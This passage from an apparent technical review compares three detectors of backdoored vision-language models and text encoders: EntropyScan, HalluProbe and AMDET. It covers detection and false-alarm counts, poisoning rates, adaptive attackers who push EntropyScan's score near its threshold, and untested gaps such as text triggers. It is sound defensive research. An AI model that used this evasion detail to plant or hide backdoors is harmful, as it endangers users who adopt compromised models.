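| Tsallis, q = 2 | 0.984 | 0.966 |

Tsallis entropy helped most with ShadowCast, where it raised the average AUC from 0.799 to 0.892. A separate test varied q, the parameter that determines how much large attention weights count, on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5:

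| Model | q = 1 | q = 1.5 | q = 2 | q = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.867 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.871 | 0.875 |

Tsallis entropy with q = 1 is Shannon entropy, so the first column is a second measurement of its performance. On the smaller model, going from q = 1 to q = 2 gains only 0.023 here, compared with 0.093 in the test on ShadowCast. The q test evidently covered only some of the models, because its AUC at q = 2 is 0.879, while the overall average is 0.966. Both results could be correct if the subset happened to suit Shannon entropy, but then the advantage of q = 2 depends heavily on which models one tests.

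A gain of 0.023 could also be incidental, since replacing the COCO 2017 photographs with COCO 2014 changed the average AUC by 0.031. The dip at q = 1.5 on the larger model also suggests incidental variation, because Tsallis entropy changes smoothly with q and there is no obvious reason for detection to get worse between q = 1 and q = 1.5 and then improve again.

Detection works about as well at q = 5 as at q = 2, so the signal is very unlikely to come from the many small attention weights, which contribute almost nothing at q = 5. For example, if one head puts half of its attention on a single token and another spreads that half over nine tokens, with the remainder spread evenly in both cases, the first head's sum of powers is about 9 times as large as the second's at q = 2 and about 6,500 times as large at q = 5. The average over heads at q = 5 therefore reflects almost only the heads in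 which one or a few tokens dominate. The result fits the conjecture that a few very concentrated heads carry much of the signal.

The 0.034 gap in average AUC between Rényi and Tsallis entropy is hard to interpret without knowing the Rényi order. At an order close to 1, Rényi entropy is nearly the same as Shannon entropy, which would explain why the average AUCs of Rényi and Shannon entropy differ by only 0.001. Calculating Rényi entropy at order 2 from the saved attention weights would take very little compute and would show how much of Tsallis entropy's advantage comes from the averaging and scoring steps.

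Ge and colleagues report only average AUCs for the 13-billion-parameter model, and these are similar to those for the smaller model. They do not report how many of the larger models EntropyScan flagged or whether it flagged any clean ones.

EntropyScan compared entropies, values of q and layers on the same attacks that it used for its main results. In TrojAI, by contrast, teams built their detectors with one set of models, and the organisers scored them on models the teams had not seen. EntropyScan has few settings to tune, so the bias from reusing the same attacks is probably small, but only a test on new models and new attacks would measure it.

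## When does the signature separate clean from poisoned models, and when does it fail?

EntropyScan flagged 93 of 96 backdoored models and no clean ones, but the test covered only three attacks and two model families, both from 2023. All three models it missed came from ShadowCast, the attack that makes a model misdescribe ordinary pictures of a chosen subject. Ge and colleagues also used ShadowCast in two experiments that show where the method weakens, one in which they varied the number of poisoned samples and one in which the attacker knew how the detector worked.

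### Strong and weak backdoors

Ge and colleagues trained one ShadowCast model for each of the attack's four tasks at each of eight poisoning rates. The rates match those of Xu and colleagues, who added between 5 and 200 poisoned samples to 3,500 clean ones. Each row of the table averages four models. The last column gives the equivalent shift in standard deviations, again assuming that the entropies are normally distributed with equal spread.

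| Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Average per-model AUC | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14% | 16.2% | 0.766 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.28% | 21.9% | 0.773 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.57% | 48.8% | 0.836 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.86% | 73.4% | 0.883 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 1.42% | 81.4% | 0.914 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.85% | 88.3% | 0.930 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 4.28% | 95.2% | 1.000 | too large to estimate |
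| 200 | 5.71% | 94.5% | 1.000 | too large to estimate |

The average AUC crosses EntropyScan's threshold of 0.8 between 10 and 20 poisoned samples. Linear interpolation between those two rows puts the crossing at about 14 samples, or 0.4% of the data. At that level of poisoning, the attack would work about a third of the time.

Ge and colleagues reply that detection is reliable when the attack success rate is high, so the backdoors that escape are the weak ones. The weakest were even weaker than the table suggests, because LLaVA-1.5 gave the attacker's answer about half of the time after clean training in the task about video games and health. If clean models never gave the attacker's answer in the other three tasks, the average success rate across all four tasks would be 12.5% without any poison, compared with 16.2% with five poisoned samples.

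But the averages don't show that every missed backdoor was weak. An average AUC below 0.8 means that at least one of the four models scored below 0.8, so EntropyScan missed at least one model with 5 poisoned samples and at least one with 10. The third missed model could have any poisoning rate up to 2.85%, where the attack worked 88% of the time on average. Publishing each model's AUC and attack success rate would show whether all three missed backdoors were weak.

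The same reasoning shows that EntropyScan flagged five or six of the eight models with 5 or 10 poisoned samples. It did not flag any of their clean counterparts, which supposedly differed only in lacking those samples. Five samples can influence at most 10 of about 215 training updates. One explanation is that the clean models were already close to the threshold, so the small effect of the poison was enough to cross it.

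The trend in the table also suggests that clean fine-tunes may have a high AUC. Going from 10 poisoned samples to 5 lowered the average AUC by only 0.007, and a straight line through those two points gives about 0.76 at zero samples. Two noisy points are a poor basis for extrapolation. However, Ge and colleagues expect a benign model's z-scores to cluster around zero, which would put its AUC near 0.5. For the clean counterparts to score that low, the average would have to fall by more than 0.25 between five poisoned samples and none. If clean fine-tunes do score about 0.76, EntropyScan has little margin against false alarms.

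### Strength or amount of poison?

A defender also needs to know whether the shift in entropy depends on how well the backdoor works or on how much of the training data the attacker altered. The ShadowCast series doesn't separate these explanations because the backdoor's effectiveness and the amount of altered data increase together.

ImgTrojan, which links particular pictures to a jailbreak prompt, offers a better comparison. In Tao and colleagues' original experiments, the AntiGPT prompt was far more effective than the "hypothetical response" prompt at every poisoning rate. Yet Ge and colleagues report nearly equal average AUCs for the two, 0.998 and 0.987. If their models behaved like the originals, the strength of the backdoor had little effect on the entropy.

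This would be a problem for detecting attacks that need very few samples. With AntiGPT, a single poisoned image among 9,198 produced harmful answers 60.0% of the time, about as often as nine images did (61.4%). EntropyScan may never have been tested on such a model. If the benchmark's lowest poisoning rate of 0.01% is a mislabelled 1%, all the ImgTrojan models in the tests were trained on at least 92 poisoned images. Ge and colleagues' reply about weak backdoors does not cover a strong backdoor created with only a handful of samples.

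The ShadowCast attack had a 0% success rate on both models in *BackdoorVLM*. According to the paper, the attack was designed to confuse similar concepts, while the benchmark requires swapping concepts from different categories. The resulting models were trained on poisoned data but have no working backdoor. Running EntropyScan on them, and on clean models trained the same way, would show whether it detects backdoors or only unusual training data.

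### Triggers and targets

*BackdoorVLM* also covers many kinds of attack that the EntropyScan tests leave out. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for some of the paper's 12 attacks at a poisoning rate of about 1%. The target is a fixed refusal for every attack listed except ShadowCast, where it is a substituted concept.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Tested with EntropyScan |
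|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the text | 100.0 | 99.9 | No |
| Sentence in the text | 100.0 | 100.0 | No |
| Noise patch | 0.0 | 5.2 | No |
| Blended picture | 97.3 | 64.3 | No |
| Stripes | 0.0 | 14.0 | No |
| A specific picture (ImgTrojan) | 99.9 | 94.9 | On LLaVA-1.5 |
| Ordinary pictures of a subject (ShadowCast) | 0.0 | 0.0 | On LLaVA-1.5 |
| Image and text pattern (VL-Trojan) | 100.0 | 100.0 | On Otter |

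Text triggers are the most worrying gap because they almost always succeed with little poisoned data, and training on them may leave the visual tokens unchanged. Neither the benchmark nor the EntropyScan tests include warping triggers.

The range of targets is also narrow. Ge and colleagues' models misdescribe a subject, obey harmful requests or give a fixed sentence about a banana. None appends a phrase to an otherwise normal answer or describes every picture as the same unrelated image. An appended phrase might be hard to detect because the poisoned answers are mostly correct, so training on them may change the model less. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

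The target also affects which parts of the model can hold the backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* trained LLaVA-1.5 with a patch trigger at a poisoning rate of 5%. Training only the vision encoder worked better than training only the language model for making the model see every triggered picture as one particular image (85.6% against 45.7%). Training only the language model worked better for substituting one concept for another (64.0% against 41.4%). EntropyScan's result can depend on which weights changed, so a fair test would vary the target and the trained parts together. Ge and colleagues trained all their models with LoRA and report no separate test of backdoors confined to the encoder.

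They also tested each attack on only one model family. They conclude from the perfect scores on Otter that VL-Trojan is easy to detect, but detection could be easy because of Otter rather than the attack. Testing VL-Trojan on LLaVA-1.5 would help separate the two explanations. It would also be a harder test, because VL-Trojan is in practice a text backdoor on LLaVA-1.5 unless the attacker adds training examples with only half of the trigger.

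*BackdoorVLM* says its backdoored models will be released, and EntropyScan needs only a few seconds for each. A test would also need matched models fine-tuned on clean data, because the benchmark uses the original models as its clean baseline and fine-tuning greatly changed how they write. Qwen2.5-VL's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, rose from 37.6 to about 138 after fine-tuning. *BackdoorVLM* warns that such changes can reflect format and style. Without matched clean models, a tester could mistake a new captioning style for a backdoor.

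### Newer models

Ge and colleagues tested no current-generation models. LLaVA-1.5 and Otter both date from 2023, and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 is larger but has the same design. Success on an old model is weak evidence of success on a new one, since BYE detected patches well on LLaVA-1.5 but poorly on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL.

There is some indirect evidence that attention entropy still carries information in newer models. Guo and colleagues turned BYE into a test of whole models and ran it on InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. They scored each model by the highest value of BYE's separation index in any layer. For each attack they had 24 backdoored models of each type, or 72 in total, all with a poisoning rate of 5%. Judging from the precision and recall, the adapted BYE flagged:

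- 68 of the 72 models with a patch trigger
- 67 of the 72 models with VL-Trojan
- 24 of the 72 models with a trigger that alters the image's colours
- 8 of the 72 clean models

The result for patches is compatible with BYE's failure on two of these models because the tasks are different. To clean a training set, BYE must identify which group of samples is poisoned, while the adapted version only has to detect that there are two groups. The adapted version can therefore succeed even if the poisoned samples have the higher entropy. The poor result for colour triggers fits the earlier finding that a trigger across the whole image need not concentrate attention.

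This test still requires the poisoned training data, so it shows that entropy can respond to triggered images in newer models. EntropyScan needs clean images to have unusual entropies in those models, which the test doesn't show. The eight false alarms are also a concern because they amount to 11% of the clean models.

Some newer designs don't have the attention row that EntropyScan uses. According to Qwen, the language model of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers in groups of four. The first three layers in each group use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and only the last uses ordinary attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of computing a softmax weight for each one, so layer 0 has no probability distribution over the visual tokens.

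A defender could instead use the first ordinary attention layer, layer 3 (counting from 0). But by then the tokens have exchanged information through three layers, so the entropy could change because of the weights in any of them, and it would depend on the question's content as well as its length. Ge and colleagues found that the signal in LLaVA-1.5 faded quickly with depth, so there is no good reason to assume the threshold of 0.8 would work.

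### An attacker who knows the test

Ge and colleagues also tested EntropyScan against ShadowCast attackers who knew about it and tried to avoid detection. At the strongest setting, the AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.813, and the attack success rate fell from 80.9% to 70.3%. Ge and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between hiding the backdoor and keeping it effective, and conclude that EntropyScan is resilient.

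The attack weakened somewhat but still worked on more than two-thirds of inputs. This weakening doesn't explain the whole fall in AUC. Ordinary ShadowCast models with 30 poisoned samples had a similar success rate, 73.4%, and an average AUC of 0.883. At the mildest setting, the AUC fell to 0.874 while the success rate stayed about the same, at 81.4%.

The remaining margin is small. An AUC of 0.813 corresponds to a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 at the threshold. Choosing the 200 images at random is enough to give a single model's AUC a standard error of about 0.02, larger than the margin of 0.013. Ge and colleagues do not say how many models each figure covers. If 0.813 is an average, some of the models may well have passed.

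The experiment also stops before the AUC reaches 0.8. Stronger settings would be needed to tell whether an attack that passes the test would still be useful to the attacker. The results make this plausible, at least for an attack that starts with a moderate AUC. VL-Trojan starts at 1.000 on Otter and might be harder to hide, but Ge and colleagues report this experiment only for ShadowCast.

Outside evidence also suggests that visual attention entropy does not respond to every backdoor. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) rebuilt the entropy statistic as an input detector and found an AUC near 1 for patch and blended triggers but near chance for some other attacks, including one that is inactive under ordinary inspection. This detector compares triggered images with clean ones in the same model, while EntropyScan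 compares two models on clean images, so the detector's AUC for an attack doesn't show whether EntropyScan would flag a model with that backdoor.

### Conditions for separation

The table rates each condition by the evidence for EntropyScan itself. "Doubtful" means that results exist but are mixed, incomplete or too close to the threshold.

| Condition | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowCast on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 150 or more poisoned samples | Supported | Average AUC of 1.000 |
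| ImgTrojan on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Supported | All models flagged, though probably none with only a few poisoned images |
| VL-Trojan on Otter-3B | Supported | All models flagged |
| Clean fine-tunes trained with the same settings as the attack | Supported | None of 96 flagged, but many are near-copies |
| ShadowCast with 10 or fewer poisoned samples | Doubtful | Average AUC below 0.8; two or three of eight models missed |
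| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Doubtful | Average AUC of 0.871, but no counts of detections or false alarms |
| An attacker who knows the test | Doubtful | AUC of 0.813 at the strongest setting, with the attack still working 70.3% of the time |
| A strong backdoor from a handful of samples | Untested | One image was enough for Tao and colleagues |
| Patch, blended, striped or warped images on LLaVA-1.5 | Untested | Only input detectors and methods that need the training data have results |
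| Text triggers on LLaVA-1.5 | Untested | Visual tokens may not change |
| Backdoors from full fine-tuning or in the vision encoder alone | Untested | Both work as attacks in *BackdoorVLM* |
| Clean fine-tunes with other data, settings or answer styles | Untested | Clean models may already score close to 0.8 |
| Current models with ordinary attention in layer 0 | Untested | Adapted BYE detects some backdoors, but only with the training data |
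| Models with linear attention in layer 0 | Untested | The statistic would need a new definition and threshold |

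## How does attention entropy compare with other tests of a whole model?

Two other methods test a finished model without access to the trigger or the training data. HalluProbe, which Guo and colleagues published in November 2026, looks for the attacker's target among the words a model invents. AMDET, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Assimilation Matters* (2025), searches for an input that activates the backdoor. AMDET tests the text encoders of CLIP-type models, not models that write answers.

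### HalluProbe: amplifying invented words

When a picture is hard to make out, a vision-language model relies more on its language prior, the probabilities it would give to words without the picture. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed models a picture of a black banana and gradually added noise to it. The probability of "black" fell, and the models came to favour "yellow" and "green".

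Their remedy, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), computes the scores for the next word twice, once from the clear picture and once from a noisy copy. Let ℓ(y) be the score of word y before the softmax with the clear picture, and ℓ′(y) its score with the noisy one. VCD chooses the next word from the combined score

(1 + α) ℓ(y) − α ℓ′(y)

This penalises words that gain support as the picture gets worse. HalluProbe swaps the two pictures, so that it favours those words:

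(1 + λ) ℓ′(y) − λ ℓ(y)

Guo and colleagues set λ to 1. Suppose a backdoored model sees a skier and the attacker's target word is "dog":

| Word | Clear picture | Noisy picture | VCD | HalluProbe's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 10 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| dog | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

VCD produces "person" and the swapped formula produces "dog". Guo and colleagues show a similar real case, in which a backdoored model described a skier correctly with VCD but wrote about a dog skiing in mid-air with the swapped formula. The swapped formula reveals the model's preference for the target word, which a clear picture usually overrides.

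The full test has five steps:

1. Take 100 clean images from COCO and make a copy of each that is so noisy that people can see only outlines.
2. Have the suspect model describe each image twice, in up to 64 tokens, once with VCD and once with the swapped formula.
3. Keep the words that appear only in the second description.
4. Pool these words over all the images and compute each word's share of the pool.
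5. Subtract the second-largest share from the largest, and flag the model if the gap is more than 0.023.

If the pool has 2,000 words, of which 90 are "dog" and 30 are "man", the shares are 0.045 and 0.015. The gap is 0.030, so HalluProbe flags the model. If the two most common words appeared 34 and 30 times, the gap would be 0.002 and the model would pass.

The test needs both descriptions. On LLaVA-NeXT with patch triggers, its accuracy was 97.9% with both, 72.9% without VCD and 60.4% without the swapped formula. Short descriptions also make the test less accurate. With a limit of 16 tokens on Qwen3-VL, it missed half of the backdoored models.

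### Results on six attacks

Guo and colleagues tested HalluProbe and their adaptation of BYE on the same models, 24 backdoored and 24 clean for each combination of model type and attack. The table gives HalluProbe's accuracy in percent.

| Attack | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (patch) | 93.8 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| VL-Trojan | 91.7 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| Colour change | 89.6 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
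| VLOOD | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| BadToken | 89.6 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| MTAttack (several targets) | 93.8 | 91.7 | 95.8 |

The paper's summary gives an accuracy above 90%. The average was 93.4%, but accuracy was 90% or lower for four of the 18 combinations. In total, HalluProbe flagged 405 of the 432 backdoored models.

HalluProbe has the same false alarms under every attack, with two for InternVL2.5, one for LLaVA-NeXT and two for Qwen3-VL. Guo and colleagues therefore seem to have reused 24 clean models of each type, which makes the false alarm rate 5 in 72, or about 7%. If 1 in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, only about 12% of the models HalluProbe flagged would have one.

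HalluProbe was compared with five other detectors, which were adapted to judge whole models. BYE came closest to it, with an average accuracy of 84%. ToT, which checks whether a model's answer changes when the question is reworded, reached 82%. TCAP reached 73%, and STRIP, an older input detector, reached 72%. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger for each possible output, reached 67% and did well only on patches. HalluProbe outperformed all five, even though all but Neural Cleanse had the advantage of seeing triggered inputs.

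This comparison does not include EntropyScan. Guo and colleagues do not cite it, although it appeared six months earlier. Ge and colleagues could not have included HalluProbe, and they report scores for only one other detector, Activation Clustering. Nobody has published a direct comparison of EntropyScan and HalluProbe.

### The threshold and the target word

HalluProbe needs no reference model, but setting its threshold requires models known to be backdoored. Guo and colleagues set it at 0.023 using a separate group of LLaVA-NeXT models with patch triggers, then kept that value for every test. The choice of calibration models mattered little. Calibrating on each combination separately would have given thresholds between 0.018 and 0.027, and on LLaVA-NeXT, switching the calibration attack changed accuracy by at most about four points.

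However, all these models had the same kind of backdoor, which replaces one word with another. The main tests replaced "person" with "dog", and five other pairs, such as "car" and "truck", gave similar results. A backdoor that produces a fixed sentence could be much harder to detect. If a model wrote the same refusal for many noisy pictures, every word of the refusal would appear about equally often, so the gap between the two most common words would be close to zero. This prediction is based on the formula, and Guo and colleagues did not test it.

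MTAttack is the closest test of this, because it gives one model several target words. HalluProbe still flagged 68 of 72 such models. In the model that Guo and colleagues examined, with "cat", "dog" and "banana" as targets, one word gained much more than the other two. They do not know why, so the same may not happen with the words of a sentence.

Guo and colleagues also left out attacks that keep the original captions. *CBV* (2026), by several of the same researchers, describes one that works about as well as attacks that change the captions. Guo and colleagues suggest that stronger amplification might expose such backdoors, but they report no results.

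A clean model's ordinary biases could cause false alarms. Guo and colleagues describe the words that clean models hallucinate as largely random, but Leng and colleagues found that models given distorted pictures were more likely to hallucinate objects that are common in COCO, or that often appear next to something in the picture, such as objects usually found with a dining table. A clean model fine-tuned on chest X-rays might similarly report lungs in every blurred photograph. HalluProbe would flag the model if "lungs" dominated the pool.

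### AMDET: searching for the trigger's effect

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which place matching pictures and captions close together in the same vector space. LLaVA-1.5 uses only the image encoder. The text encoder has other uses, including image search and text-to-image generation. An attacker who backdoors the text encoder can make every caption containing the trigger produce the vector for, say, "cat".

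Wang and colleagues found that the encoder's output vectors for all the tokens in a triggered caption become alike, which they call feature assimilation. They measured this by the average cosine similarity between these vectors, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The average was typically around 0.8 for triggered captions and lower for clean ones.

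They trace the effect to attention. In a clean model, most attention goes to the marker at the start of the text, but in a backdoored model it moves to the trigger when one is present. Each token's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so if all tokens put most of their weight on the trigger, their outputs are nearly the same.

The proof by Wang and colleagues explains why attention to the start marker does not have the same effect by assuming that the marker's value vector is short compared with those of other tokens, and that attention is even more concentrated on a trigger than on the marker. Suppose two tokens each give 90% of their attention to a shared token and 10% to themselves, and all three value vectors are perpendicular. The two outputs have a similarity of 0.99 if the vectors are equally long, but 0.45 if the shared token's vector is a tenth as long as the others.

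AMDET tries to produce this effect without knowing the trigger. Searching through words is impractical, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵏ triggers of length k. AMDET instead inserts one artificial vector after the start marker and adjusts its numbers by gradient descent on 4,000 ordinary prompts. The search has three aims:

- The token outputs should become alike.
- The encoder's output should differ from its output for the same prompt without the vector.
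- The output should differ from what a trusted model, called the anchor, produces for the same prompt with the vector.

AMDET classifies the model as backdoored if the vector it finds meets three conditions. The average similarity between tokens must exceed 0.8 on at least 99% of test prompts. The cosine between the new output and the original must be negative on at least 95% of them. Finally, at least 80% of the curvature values measured in a small region around the vector must be positive, which indicates that the loss, the quantity the search minimises, is shaped like a smooth bowl there.

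### Results on 3,600 encoders

Wang and colleagues tested the text encoders of CLIP, LongCLIP (which accepts longer captions) and SigLIP (which has a different training objective). They trained 1,800 backdoored encoders and fine-tuned 1,800 clean ones. The backdoors had triggers from 1 to 15 tokens long and either a text or an image as the target. The table averages results over the two kinds of target.

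| Encoder | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.5% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| LongCLIP | 88.1% | 96.3% | 92.0% |
| SigLIP | 100% | 79.2% | 88.4% |

AMDET's overall F1 is 89.90%, and a scan takes an average of 336 seconds on one RTX 4090 graphics card. The percentages correspond to 1,600 detections and about 156 false alarms. All the false alarms were on CLIP and LongCLIP, where AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean encoders.

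Results from a further experiment on CLIP look worse, with 75.7% precision and 97.3% recall under apparently the same settings. If half of those encoders were clean, AMDET flagged about 31% of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference from the main result.

AMDET remained effective against an attacker who penalised similarity between tokens during training. At the strongest setting, the attack still worked 97.5% of the time, and AMDET found 97.1% of the backdoored encoders. EntropyScan's AUC fell almost to its threshold in a comparable test. However, Wang and colleagues do not report how much the penalty reduced the similarity, so a stronger penalty might still evade AMDET. Guo and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about HalluProbe.

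### Is an official release a clean reference?

AMDET depends on its anchor, which is the official release or an earlier model of the same family. Without the part of the loss that compares the suspect model with the anchor, AMDET found none of the backdoored encoders. Both AMDET and EntropyScan therefore assume that the developer's own model is benign.

Even on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder, Wang and colleagues' search produced a vector that made the encoder ignore the rest of the caption. An image generator using this vector drew nearly the same picture for different prompts, much as it would with a planted backdoor. They call this a natural backdoor feature and don't suggest that anybody planted it. They attribute it to a general weakness of the model, similar to the one that lets small image changes fool classifiers on almost any picture.

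The curvature condition is meant to filter out such features. A planted backdoor usually sits in a smooth bowl because training optimised it directly, whereas the surroundings of a natural feature are irregular. Raising the required share of positive curvature from 60% to 90% increased precision from 63% to 78% but lowered recall from 100% to 90%.

Released models can also learn a backdoor by accident from their training data. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, in a public dataset of web images. They then searched for a corresponding trigger in a ResNet-50 model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains its own versions of CLIP. The pattern they recovered worked on 98.9% of the ordinary test images they added it to.

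The problem also occurs in models other than CLIP. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. Some of the triggers it describes made one normally trained classifier label every cat in the test as a bird.

None of this shows that the official LLaVA-1.5 has a backdoor. LLaVA-1.5 does not use CLIP's text encoder, and its image encoder is not the OpenCLIP model with the cake trigger. But "official" only means that the model came from its developer, and a reference model can still have exploitable triggers.

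EntropyScan may still detect an added backdoor when the reference has a natural one. A fine-tuned suspect usually inherits the natural backdoor, so it affects both models' attention, and a backdoor that somebody adds later can still cause a difference. But EntropyScan cannot detect the inherited backdoor itself, so an exact copy of a backdoored reference would pass. AMDET has the same limitation because its search avoids inputs to which the suspect and the anchor respond alike. HalluProbe uses no reference, so it could test the official release directly.

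### The three methods side by side

| | EntropyScan | HalluProbe | AMDET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Attention weights in layer 0 | Scores for every possible next word, and control over how the model picks words | Weights of the text encoder, to compute gradients |
| Data needed | 200 clean images | 100 clean images | 4,000 text prompts |
| Reference needed | Official release with the same architecture | None, but known backdoored models to set the threshold | Official release or an earlier model of the same family |
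| What the attacker's target must look like | Anything, if the training shifts attention on clean images | One word that dominates the invented words | One fixed output for any text with the trigger |
| Time per model | 4.4 seconds on four V100s | 1,932 seconds on LLaVA-NeXT | 336 seconds on one RTX 4090 |
| Models tested | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Otter-3B | InternVL2.5-8B, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B | Text encoders of CLIP, LongCLIP and SigLIP |
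| Backdoored models flagged | 93 of 96 | 405 of 432 | 1,600 of 1,800 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 96 | 5 of 72 | About 156 of 1,800 |
| Reported score | F1 of 98.5% | Accuracy above 90% | F1 of 89.90% |

HalluProbe is slow because it generates two descriptions of each image and needs two sets of scores for every word, which can take 256 passes through the model per image. Still, half an hour is a short time for a check that a defender runs once before adopting a model.

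EntropyScan has the highest score, but this does not show that it is the best detector. Comparing counts of detections and false alarms avoids the mismatch between F1 and accuracy, but the test sets still differ and have no model in common. AMDET also performs a different kind of task, since it examines an encoder that LLaVA-1.5 does not contain.

VL-Trojan is the only attack on which both EntropyScan and HalluProbe were tested. EntropyScan flagged every VL-Trojan model, and HalluProbe flagged 68 of 72. But the two methods were tested on different models for this attack. EntropyScan's were versions of Otter, on which Activation Clustering also made no mistakes, while HalluProbe's were newer models with a different design.

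The backdoors also differ in strength. In HalluProbe's main tests, each group of backdoored models had an average attack success rate of at least 87%. EntropyScan was also tested on weak ShadowCast backdoors, which account for most of its misses. AMDET's 1,800 clean encoders were all fine-tuned on captions from a single dataset, so they provide less evidence about its false alarm rate than the same number of more varied encoders would.

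A fair comparison would run EntropyScan and HalluProbe on the same models, such as those from *BackdoorVLM*, whose targets include substituted words and fixed refusals.

### Which methods could a defender combine?

EntropyScan examines the early layers of the language model, while HalluProbe examines its output. EntropyScan can therefore miss a backdoor confined to the later layers if the model's answers to clean images stay the same. HalluProbe can detect a backdoor in any layer, as long as the target word has become more likely. But it may miss long or varied targets, such as ImgTrojan's jailbreak prompts and ShadowCast's misleading descriptions, most of which EntropyScan flagged.

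How to combine the two methods depends on whether a missed backdoor or a false alarm is worse. The table assumes that 1 in 100 models has a backdoor, that EntropyScan's false alarm rate is 3.1% (the upper bound from its 96 clean models), and that the two methods make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
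| EntropyScan alone | 96.9% | 3.1% | 24% |
| HalluProbe alone | 93.8% | 6.9% | 12% |
| Flag if either does | 99.8% | 9.8% | 9% |
| Flag only if both do | 90.8% | 0.2% | 81% |

Requiring both flags makes an alarm far more credible, but it also lets through any backdoor that either method cannot detect. Assuming that the flags are independent is also optimistic, because a clean model adapted to X-rays could have both unusual attention and a bias toward an invented word. A sensible compromise is to investigate a model after one flag and reject it after two.

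AMDET would add nothing to a check of LLaVA-1.5, but it suits image generators and search systems that use a CLIP text encoder. *InverTune* (2025) describes a similar search on CLIP's image encoder for a small image pattern that changes how the model matches pictures with text.

EntropyScan may not respond to text triggers inside the language model itself, and Guo and colleagues report no separate results for them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) offers a possible solution, but so far only for text-only models. Its method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, computes a statistic for every token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with the same statistic in a group of clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token is often part of the trigger, even though the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens in most of the experiments. The defender never has to run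 the suspect model, but does need a collection of clean fine-tunes, which would also help in choosing a better threshold for EntropyScan.
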